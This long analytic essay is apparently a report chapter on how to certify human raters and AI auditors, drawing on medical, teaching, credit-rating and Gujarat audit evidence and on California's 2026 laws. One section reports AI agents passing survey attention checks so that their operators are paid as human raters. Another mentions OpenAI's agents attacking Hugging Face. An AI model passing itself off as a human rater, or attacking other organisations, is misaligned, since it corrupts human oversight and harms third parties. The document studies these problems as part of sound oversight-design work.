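The ratings predicted none of these outcomes. The confidence intervals for the exam and the overall rating overlap slightly, so patients may still benefit a little from being treated by a highly rated doctor. But the gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would usually produce. Supervisors also give a separate rating for medical knowledge, the same competence the exam tests, and even that rating showed no link, as ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) points out. ABIM runs the exam and employs Bradley Gray, the study's lead author, so it has an interest in this result. Its claim of "a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes is too strong for an observational study, because doctors who study hard for an exam may also be more conscientious on the ward.

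Supervisors may be poor judges of knowledge, but they may also use the rating scale differently from one another. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* shows that some training programs gave much lower knowledge ratings than their doctors' exam scores would suggest. Suppose ratings correlate 0.5 with competence within each program, all programs train equally good doctors, and strictness varies as much between programs as ratings do within them. The correlation across all programs is then 0.35. A certifier who collects references from many employers has the same problem. She could ask each employer to rank its own staff, or have all the employers rate the same few recorded cases to see which are strict.

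Supervisors' ratings predict an outcome better when supervisors can observe it. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients described their doctors in the first year of independent practice. It also mentions a study of surgeons in which combined ratings showed no association with complications. A manager's reference may therefore be useful evidence of how an overseer deals with colleagues, but not of how many faults she finds. A manager under pressure to release a product may even give her a low rating for doing her job well, if that keeps delaying the release.

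The exam result is encouraging for anyone who wants to test AI overseers' knowledge. But examiners in such a young field may be wrong, so it would be safer to test narrower skills, such as interpreting a confidence interval or following an agent's actions through its logs.

The validation would also be hard to repeat. Gray and colleagues had about 16,000 deaths within seven days in their data, and their estimate still ranges from 3% to 13%. With a tenth of the data, the interval would have been about three times as wide and included zero. Serious accidents with AI systems are too rare and too varied for this kind of study, so a certifier has to use more frequent outcomes, such as faults that later reviewers find.

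### Licences and degrees

The medical study compared high and low scores, but did not test whether it matters that a doctor holds a certificate. That question is usually hard to answer, because people without the required qualification aren't allowed to do the work. New York City's schools were an exception because they couldn't find enough certified teachers. About 60% of the teachers they hired in the 1999–2000 school year had no certificate.

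Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, compared the test results of these teachers' students with those of certified teachers' students in grades four to eight. They estimated the equation

$$A_{it} = \beta_g X_{it} + \gamma_g \bar{X}^{c}_{it} + \zeta_g \bar{X}^{s}_{it} + \delta W_{it} + \pi_{gt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here A is student i's score in year t. X describes the student, including the previous year's scores, and the two averages describe the student's class and school. W describes the teacher, π allows for differences between grades and years, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficients δ measure how scores differ with a teacher's certification among otherwise similar students.

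Adjusting for students changed the result greatly. The table gives differences in math scores from students of regularly certified teachers, in standard deviations of student scores. Teaching Fellows and Teach for America members entered teaching through short alternative programs.

| Teachers | Before adjusting for students | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Teaching Fellows | −0.20 | +0.01 |
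| Teach for America | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Recruited from abroad | −0.48 | −0.03 |

Certified teachers had looked better mainly because they taught students who were already doing well. It would be easy to misjudge AI overseers in the same way. If a company assigns its certified staff to simpler systems, those staff will have fewer accidents even if the certificate is worthless. To avoid this, the company could assign cases at random or give certified and uncertified staff some of the same cases.

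The study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit from regular certification compared with none. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference in math runs from about 0.006 in favour of certified teachers to 0.010 in favour of uncertified ones. By comparison, the best quarter of elementary school math teachers raised scores by 0.33 more than the worst quarter. If teachers' effectiveness follows a bell curve, a teacher one standard deviation more effective than another raises student scores by about 0.13 more. A certificate adds at most about a twentieth of that.

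The Teaching Fellows may have had other strengths that made up for their lack of training. Fewer than 15% of applicants became Fellows, after a process that included a four- to five-hour interview, and they had attended more selective colleges. But the ordinary uncertified teachers had attended slightly less selective colleges than certified teachers, and fewer had done any graduate study (15% against 36%), yet their students did just as well.

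Degrees and grades weren't much better as proxies. Among the Teaching Fellows, neither the selectivity of a person's college nor her undergraduate grades had a statistically significant relationship with her students' progress. Kane and colleagues add that earlier research had consistently failed to find that teachers with master's degrees were more effective. This evidence doesn't support a company rule that requires raters to have a master's degree but accepts any subject. Requiring a specialised degree can make sense if the work depends on that knowledge, since someone who knows no biology can't tell whether a biological protocol would work.

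These results show that a licence can be nearly useless for choosing between people whom employers already consider suitable, and many candidates for certification as AI overseers will be in that position. However, schools had already hired every teacher in the study, so certification might still keep out people whom no school would want. Test scores are also a proxy for what a good teacher achieves.

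Kane and colleagues recommend relying on performance in a teacher's first two years, which predicted later effectiveness better than certification did. A certifier of AI overseers could similarly issue provisional certificates and renew them only for people who do well. The certifier would need to measure their performance, which is harder for overseers, whose mistakes can go undetected, than for teachers whose students take the same kind of test every year.

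### Years of experience

The correlation between years of experience and job performance is 0.07. This is more likely because people learn quickly at first and then level off than because they learn almost nothing from practice.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Mortality higher for patients treated by inexperienced hospitalists, study finds*, researchers followed 3,860 hospital doctors who stayed in practice for at least four years. In the doctors' first year, 10.5% of their patients died within 30 days, compared with 9.97% in their second year. Further experience made little difference. Since all of these doctors stayed in practice, the improvement can't have come from bad doctors leaving after a year.

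Kane and colleagues also compared each teacher's results over time. Certified teachers' students scored 0.03 standard deviations higher in math in the teacher's second year than in the first, and 0.08 higher from the fifth year on. Teachers therefore made about 40% of this improvement by their second year.

People can improve a lot in a short period of learning even if years of experience barely correlate with performance. Suppose candidates' experience is spread evenly from 0 to 19 years, and people improve by half a standard deviation in their first year and never again. Only one candidate in 20 is a beginner, and the correlation between years of experience and performance is about 0.04. A certifier should therefore require some supervised practice, but has little reason to prefer a candidate with 15 years of experience to one with three.

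For AI overseers, the harder question is when the first year of practice begins, because each major change in the systems could make experienced overseers partly beginners again. A certificate should therefore specify the kind of system on which its holder has practised.

High turnover also means that many people are in their first year, though the effect on performance can be small. About 18% of Teach for America members were still teaching in the district by their fifth year, compared with about half of certified teachers. Kane and colleagues estimate that the extra beginners lowered student scores by only about 0.02 standard deviations. High turnover among raters may therefore harm a company less than it expects, provided that it chooses them well.

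### Screening questions that machines can pass

Companies often recruit raters online, where they can't see who is doing the work. Survey researchers have long had this problem, and many use *attention checks*. A question might tell respondents to choose "strongly disagree" regardless of their opinion. People who click through without reading tend to get it wrong.

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* that an AI agent he had built to answer surveys passed nearly all the standard attention checks. These checks still separate attentive people from careless ones, but passing one has become weaker evidence that a candidate is an attentive person, because candidates now include AI agents that can also pass.

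Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications to rate chatbot answers, 800 from attentive people and 200 from careless ones. Its check passes 95% of the attentive applicants and 20% of the careless ones, so 95% of those who pass are attentive people. Then 300 AI agents apply, and 297 of them pass. Now only 69% of those who pass are attentive people, and the correlation between passing and being an attentive person has fallen from 0.75 to 0.37. The failure rate has also fallen, from 20% to 16%, so the company might think its applicants have improved.

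This combines two of the shifts described earlier. The candidates have changed, and some are gaming the test because whoever runs the agents wants to be paid for the ratings. Harder questions wouldn't solve the problem, since they would mostly exclude people. The company could check identities or watch candidates by video, but a real person can still copy answers from a chatbot once the supervised test is over.

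This problem also affects any AI judge that a certifier compares with these raters. Suppose a judge agrees with real people on 75% of cases and with the AI agents on 95%. If agents produce 27% of the supposedly human labels, the measured agreement will be about 80%, and the judge could pass a test that it should fail.

### AI literacy and knowing when one is wrong

Basic knowledge of AI may not make a person more alert to its mistakes. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT to solve logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test, then estimated how well they had done. On average, they overestimated their scores. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident, but their estimates were less accurate.

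An overseer needs to judge her own accuracy because she must decide which cases to refer to someone else. Suppose two overseers each judge 1,000 cases, get 200 of them wrong, and refer the 250 they are least sure of to a specialist who always gets them right. If the first overseer's 250 cases include 150 of her mistakes, 50 remain. If the second cannot tell when she is wrong, her 250 cases will include only about 50 mistakes, and 150 will remain. Both would get the same score on an ordinary exam. A certifier can distinguish them by asking each overseer how confident she is in each answer and checking whether her confident answers are right more often.

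The experiment is a reason not to treat a literacy course as proof that someone can resist automation bias, though it doesn't establish that literacy makes people worse overseers. The participants were solving problems with a chatbot's help, not watching a system for faults, and confident people may be more likely to learn about AI or to describe themselves as knowledgeable. An employer could test a course by giving people the same faulty outputs before and after it, and counting how many faults they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

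### Track records from other fields

A record of correct judgements seems to be better evidence of competence than any course or licence, and Goldman thought it the best evidence available to a novice. *Superforecasters* earned their name through such records, by predicting events more accurately than nearly everyone else in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to predict developments in several fields, including AI systems' scores on certain benchmarks. The institute later compared these forecasts with the results and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both had thought AI was unlikely to reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July of that year.

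This is weaker evidence against superforecasters than it may seem, because the benchmark questions all depended largely on how fast AI would improve. Someone who misjudged the speed would get most of them wrong, and those errors are closer to one error than to several independent ones. Likewise, 20 correct forecasts that all followed from one lucky guess about the speed of progress are only slightly better evidence of an evaluator's skill than a single correct forecast.

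Still, the superforecasters, though skilled at political questions, made a large error about AI. The New York teachers' early results were a better guide to their later performance because the work was so similar, with students of the same ages taking the same kind of test. An evaluator's record with last year's models is useful to the extent that this year's models fail in similar ways. Before counting past successes, a certifier should therefore check how many were independent and how closely the old cases resemble the new work.

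## Certifying the organisations that audit AI developers

An organisation's past verdicts would be the best evidence of how well it audits AI developers, but the field is so young that few organisations have much of a record. Governments and companies therefore look at what certificates an organisation's staff hold, whether another body has vouched for it, and what ties it has to the companies it audits.

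### The chain of certificates

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for *AI management systems*. These are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops and uses AI. The auditing firm Schellman issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, had formally recognised Schellman as competent to certify others.

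Each link in this chain has its own standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published six months after Anthropic's announcement, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors. ISO/IEC 17024, which has a new 2026 edition, covers bodies that certify individuals, such as auditors. It requires these bodies to analyse what a job involves and use fair, valid and reliable exams.

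PECB, a Canadian company that certifies professionals, offers a certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems. The table lists what a candidate needs to earn the certificate and what an employer might infer from it.

| What PECB counts | What an employer infers | Why the inference may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A pass in an exam | She knows how to plan and carry out an audit | Her audits may raise problems that the exam doesn't cover |
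| Five years of work, two of them in AI management | She has learned from practice | Years of experience barely predict performance |
| 300 hours of auditing | She can find faults | The hours count even if she missed every fault |
| A signature on a code of ethics | She will report what she finds | Signing costs a dishonest auditor nothing |

The 300 hours are about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. PECB gives people who pass the same exam different titles, from provisional auditor to senior lead auditor, depending on how long they have worked and audited. Most of the benefit of experience comes early, so an employer has little reason to pay extra for the senior title.

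Accreditors also watch some audits in progress. They can notice when auditors don't follow their own method, but they will probably miss any hidden problem that the auditors miss. Each organisation mainly checks that the next one follows good procedures, and nobody has to find out how often the audit verdicts are right.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means only that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI and follows them. The company could still release a dangerous model. An auditor who is good at checking procedures may not know how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

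A case from medical devices shows how certification can miss fraud. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, for more than a decade. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The European Union's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits unless they had evidence that something was wrong. An auditor could therefore do everything the rules generally required and still miss a fraud that a laboratory test might have revealed.

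### California's registry of auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. One creates a public registry, and from January 2029 nobody may carry out a *covered AI audit* in the state without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that state law requires a company to have for an AI system, so a researcher who tests a model out of curiosity doesn't have to register.

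To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also supplies its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. That basis could be valuable to a certifier, but an auditor that makes no such claims doesn't have to supply one. The statute doesn't require an exam or a minimum amount of experience, and the registry has to include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

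The law's stricter requirements apply to auditors once they have registered:

- An auditor may not audit a company if the two have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
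- The people it assigns must together have the knowledge and skills that the audit requires.

The first three are proxies for trustworthiness. The last nearly states the criterion for competence itself, so someone still has to decide what counts as evidence of competence.

Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, an auditor who hopes to join the company can audit it leniently and apply for a job the day after she finishes.

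The state relies on complaints to detect violations. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency in charge can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. But the only party that must receive the auditor's report is the company it audited, which may well complain if the audit was unfairly harsh but has no reason to if it was too lenient. A lenient audit will therefore usually come to light only if an employee of the auditor speaks up or something goes wrong later.

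The report must at least disclose the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. If a company later shows the report to a regulator, the regulator can then see what the audit did not cover.

Under the statute, licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting all the requirements for independence and competence, including the one about the team's knowledge and skills. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates and decides what to do.

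An accounting licence makes some sense as a proxy for an AI auditor's independence, since accountants have detailed rules on conflicts of interest and a board that can take away their licence. It makes less sense as a proxy for competence. Accountants' professional code requires them to be competent for the work they accept, but their licensing exams test accounting and business subjects, not the evaluation of AI models. An accountant could be very good at checking whether a developer kept the records it promised to keep, but unable to tell whether its safety tests were any good.

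### Designated verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary status. The state can designate an auditor as an *independent verification organisation* if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The legislature changed the bill so much that accounts from before late August 2026 often describe a different scheme. A 2025 version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A later version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and included audits against an "advanced safety standard".

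Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive.

An applicant for designation must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise on its staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it market rates, but the payment can't depend on its findings.

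The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider misleading statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. Each year, a designated organisation must report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The statute doesn't require organisations to report how often their earlier verdicts turned out to be wrong. The agency could, and probably should, ask for this in the criteria it is now writing.

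Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward nine days after he signed both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to set up the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029. The date from which unregistered auditors must stop work remains January 2029.

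The voluntary scheme may not last. In November 2026 the state published recommendations from the agency, which had consulted a group of experts. The recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They aren't binding, but Governor Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification into law.

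Mandatory audits would make the choice of auditors more important. A company that volunteers for an audit may want to know what is wrong with its systems, but one that needs a certificate to stay in business has a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. The state could reduce this problem by licensing auditors and assigning them to companies.

### How much an auditor should have to prove

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that SB 813 would ensure that verification organisations have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independently validated methods. The state could therefore give the same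 title to organisations of very different quality, and courts and customers would take the title seriously.

The alliance has interests on more than one side, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems auditors would examine, and EY, which sells audits. Strict entry requirements could protect established firms from new competitors. The alliance also argued that California was acting too early and should rely on companies' own impact assessments. Its arguments may still be sound despite these interests, and its four proposed requirements differ a good deal in merit.

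A minimum experience requirement is the weakest of the proxy criteria, partly because an old firm may have no experience with the newest systems. A record of similar work is more useful if somebody has checked the results. If an applicant only has to list past clients, the requirement favours auditors who kept their clients happy.

Accreditation would at least give the state a third party's inspection of the auditor's procedures. The alliance's main argument for it is that a company operating in many places shouldn't need a different kind of audit in each. This is a good reason to use common standards, but it doesn't make accreditation better evidence that an auditor finds faults.

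Independent validation of methods is the best of the four proposals because it could produce direct evidence of competence, but it is also the hardest to satisfy. The alliance says that methods are still developing and that the state might favour some too early. If few methods have passed a proper validation, a strict rule would leave California with hardly any verification organisations. The alliance might welcome that, since it wanted the state to wait.

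The state could instead certify auditors for specific kinds of work. Audits of AI companies range from a short check of one system to continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An organisation that is ready to do the short check may be years away from being able to do continuous verification. A certificate should specify which kind of audit its holder has shown it can do, much as a certificate for a reward model should specify what the model is to be used for. The agency could then demand strong evidence for the most difficult work without shutting new organisations out of the rest.

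The most demanding audits depend as much on access to non-public information as on the auditors' skill. Auditors in more established industries use such information extensively, but even the best outside assessments of AI companies have lacked it. An organisation with excellent staff can still produce a poor audit if it sees only what any customer could see, so its certification is weak evidence of an audit's quality if the terms of that audit denied it access.

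### Expertise and independence in a small field

The people who know most about how advanced AI systems fail often learned it by working for the companies that build them. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate these systems work for the developers, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often depend on companies too, because their research needs more computing power than a university can afford.

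Suppose 40 organisations might audit AI developers. Twelve have the necessary expertise, and 20 have no important ties to any developer. If expertise and independence were unrelated, about six organisations would have both. But if organisations mostly gain expertise by working with developers, perhaps only two of the 12 would be free of ties. A state that needs five auditors would then have to relax one of its requirements.

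AB 1405 addresses one kind of tie by making former employees wait 12 months before they audit work for which they had material responsibility. This seems a fair compromise, since a longer wait would make them more independent but their knowledge less useful. The field changes so quickly that even after 12 months, the company may have replaced the system a former employee knows best.

Auditors can also depend on developers for computing power. In 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the inquiry, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, so a second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

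Free access is harder to judge, because auditors have to use a company's models to investigate them, and only rich organisations could do the work if they had to pay. A certifier could distinguish between benefits that an auditor uses up in the audit and benefits it keeps. Access to the audited model for that audit only gives the auditor little reason to be lenient. General credits that it can spend on its other research are more like a gift, and it may worry about losing them.

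If a state has to relax one of its criteria, it should probably relax the rules about ties to developers before the requirement for expertise. An independent organisation that can't find the faults is of little use, and no rule will quickly give it the skill. An expert organisation that depends on developers for money can become more independent if someone else pays it. Changing who pays won't remove every tie, such as an auditor's past employment or friendships. Still, certifiers should probably spend less time looking for auditors without conflicts of interest and more time on arrangements that reduce those conflicts.

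### When auditors compete for clients

Letting companies choose their auditors might encourage auditors to improve. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has a model that is more ambitious than the final law. In it, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses verification organisations. Developers choose one of these organisations and get partial protection from lawsuits. The organisations compete to measure safety better, and lose their licences if the systems they approve don't meet the standards.

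In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that a developer wants its certificate quickly and cheaply, so a successful auditor will check only the minimum that the government requires. In many markets, buyers would object. Someone who buys a building, for example, doesn't want it to burn down and will prefer a strict inspection. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who neither built nor bought it, so its buyers may not care much how strict the auditor was.

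The threat of losing a licence could counteract this if the loss is large and likely enough. Suppose that going easy on a client earns an auditor an extra $200,000 in profit, and that losing its licence would cost it $3 million. If leniency has a 5% chance of causing that loss, the expected cost is $150,000, so leniency is profitable. It is even more profitable if the loss would come ten years later, as it might with a rare disaster, because at a 7% interest rate the expected cost is then only about half as much in today's money. But if the state rechecks enough audits to raise the chance to 20%, the expected cost of an immediate loss is $600,000, and an auditor that cares only about money will be strict.

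Assigning auditors to companies at random would remove the auditors' reason to please clients. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That is true if auditors get the same amount of work regardless of its quality. But a state could give more assignments to auditors whose findings are confirmed when someone else checks them, and auditors would then compete on accuracy.

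### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main example is credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency was too strict, he writes, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The American government officially recognised the agencies, and any penalty for inaccurate ratings would come years later and be too small to threaten them.

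The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But this doesn't prove that Moody's was trying to please its clients. The rating agencies also greatly underestimated in their models how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an honest agency with a bad model would have made many of the same mistakes.

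Older ratings of company bonds are better evidence of whether it matters who pays the rater. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose to match. A difference in skill or method between the agencies can't easily explain why the gap closed when the payment changed.

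In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Fitch didn't gain its share at random, so something else may have contributed, but the result is what Scholl would expect and the opposite of what Freedman's model requires.

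Moody's and Standard & Poor's would easily have met the Business Software Alliance's demands for experience and a record of similar work. Both had rated bonds for most of a century, and investors had good reason to trust their ratings of ordinary companies. That record was much weaker evidence that they could rate complicated new securities, and it did not protect against the incentive to please whoever was paying them.

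In 2010 Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to study a system in which an independent board would assign credit rating agencies to some new securities. The commission published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system, so there is no evidence from American finance of how well it would have worked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The scheme already had rules much like those in the new AI laws, but the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors needed certification and staff with suitable technical qualifications, could not audit a plant they also advised, and could not audit the same plant for more than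 three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new arrangement and left the others under the usual rules. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
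2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
3. A second team measured emissions again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the second team.

The researchers also sent teams to measure emissions at plants audited under the usual rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the teams found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 plants, auditors would have reported 93 as meeting the limit, and at least 52 of those reports would have been false.

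Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so a lack of skill can't have been the main cause of the false reports under the old arrangement. A certifier would not have found the problem by examining the auditors' skills, and would have overestimated their honesty under the old arrangement by testing it under the new one.

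Plants under the new arrangement also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The plants probably expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Even an honest AI audit may not have this effect if it goes only to the company.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might achieve much less if auditors could save effort by inventing readings that nobody would check. The accuracy payments began in the second year at all the plants under the new arrangement, so differences between the years could also reflect other changes.

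California's laws are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the new one:

| | Gujarat's usual system | The experiment | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company, whatever the findings |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody, as a rule | A second team, at random | The state, if it investigates a complaint |
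| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |

California's rule that payment can't depend on the findings is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that an auditor who is paid in full for a critical report may still lose next year's contract. The people Bauer-Kahan quoted were worried about this.

An AI audit is harder to recheck than a measurement of an industrial plant's emissions. A second team can measure the emissions a few days later and expect a similar result, and everyone agrees on the legal limit. A second team could also rerun some of an AI auditor's tests, or check the same logs for anything the auditor left out. A judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" would be much harder to recheck, because two honest and competent teams might disagree about it. If auditors lost money whenever they disagreed with the second team, they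 would try to guess its conclusions. A state should therefore tie payment only to the parts of an audit that have a checkable answer.

Random assignment would also have to take expertise into account. A laboratory that specialises in biology shouldn't audit a company's cybersecurity, so the state would have to choose at random among organisations with the right expertise. For some kinds of system there might be only two. Random assignment would still help, because its benefit comes mainly from the company not choosing its auditor. An organisation that is certain to get half of the audits doesn't need to please the company to get them. It might still want research funding or free computing power from the company, so the state would have to restrict those too, or pay for them itself.

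## Testing whether a qualification works, and for how long

A state that assigns auditors to AI companies still has to decide which organisations are eligible, and its entry requirements may have little to do with how accurately an organisation audits. Employers who hire raters by exam and developers who pick an AI judge by its benchmark score have the same problem. All of them can test their requirements, but a good test usually costs much more than applying the requirement, so it helps to decide first what most needs testing.

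### From a score to a decision

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Michael Kane suggests writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision. He calls this reasoning the *interpretive argument* and the case for believing it the *validity argument*. (This Kane is a specialist in educational testing, not the economist who studied New York's teachers.)

In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to decide whether new students take calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that students need algebra for calculus, that the test measures the algebra they need, and that the cut score is in the right place. It also assumes, probably without noticing, that the remedial course works. If the course teaches nothing, sending weak students to it doesn't help them, however accurate the test is. Kane thinks that hidden assumptions like this one cause more trouble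 than errors of logic.

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, apply a later, four-step version of Kane's method. The table applies those steps to an exam in which candidates look for faults in 40 recorded sessions of an AI agent's work.

| Step | What the certifier assumes | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | Examiners recognise a correct finding and mark everyone alike | Have two examiners mark the same answers without seeing names |
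| From this score to scores on similar exams | Another 40 sessions would give much the same result | Give some candidates a second set |
| From the exam to real work | People who find faults in short recordings also find them in long, live sessions | Compare exam scores with carefully checked work |
| From expected work to a certificate | The cut score is right, and certifying people this way does more good than harm | Estimate the cost of each kind of mistake and watch what happens |

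Testing organisations put great effort into the first two steps, which Margolis and colleagues say are by far the easiest to support. Kane warns that people without a written argument tend to collect the most convenient evidence and, at worst, treat one easily collected kind as a complete answer.

A rough calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the certifier is 95% confident in each of three steps and 60% confident in the step from exam to real work. If the steps are independent, her confidence in the whole argument is 0.95³ × 0.60, or 51%. Evidence that raised her confidence in each of the three strong steps to 99% would bring the total only to 58%, while raising the weak step to 90% would bring it to 77%.

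### What "valid" means

Kane's last step includes whether the decision is a good one. Some theorists would leave this out of validity, but the psychologist Samuel Messick includes it. His *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) treats validity as a matter of degree that covers the usefulness of scores and their value implications as a basis for action. On his view, if an exam identifies accurate auditors but costs so much that small nonprofits stop applying, that consequence weakens the case for its validity as a requirement.

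*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity much more narrowly. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose people who have worked at AI companies know the industry's jargon and tend to be good reviewers. A jargon quiz will then predict good reviewing, but skill at reviewing doesn't cause the quiz scores, so the quiz isn't a valid measure of that skill. Kane could accept the quiz for predicting performance if the evidence supported that use.

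I think a certifier should ask Borsboom's question, whether skill causes the scores, even if she only wants predictions, because the answer helps her guess how long they will stay accurate. Anyone can pass a jargon quiz once a list of the terms circulates. An exam on which people score well by finding faults is harder to pass without the skill. But a causal link isn't enough for certification. Skill can affect scores on an exam that leaked answers also affect, and even a good measure of skill doesn't determine where to set the passing score.

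Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for a score's meaning and support for its use. A certifier can avoid the dispute over the word by assessing the two separately. Otherwise, strong evidence that an exam measures skill may lead her to overlook a lack of evidence for requiring it.

### Following people into the job

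The step from exam scores to performance on real work is usually the weakest. The quickest way to check it is to give the exam to working evaluators and compare their scores with the accuracy of their recent verdicts. This takes a few weeks, but it has problems besides the narrow range of ability among people who are already certified. Experienced evaluators may have learned the exam's content on the job, in which case the exam might not predict which new candidates will do well. They also have nothing at stake, so the result doesn't show how well the exam will work once candidates have a reason to game it.

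It is better to test candidates before they start, as in real certification, and check their work a year later, without telling their managers or the people who grade their verdicts how they scored. But AI changes quickly, so the certifier may learn after a year that her exam was good at picking reviewers for last year's systems, without knowing whether it works for current ones.

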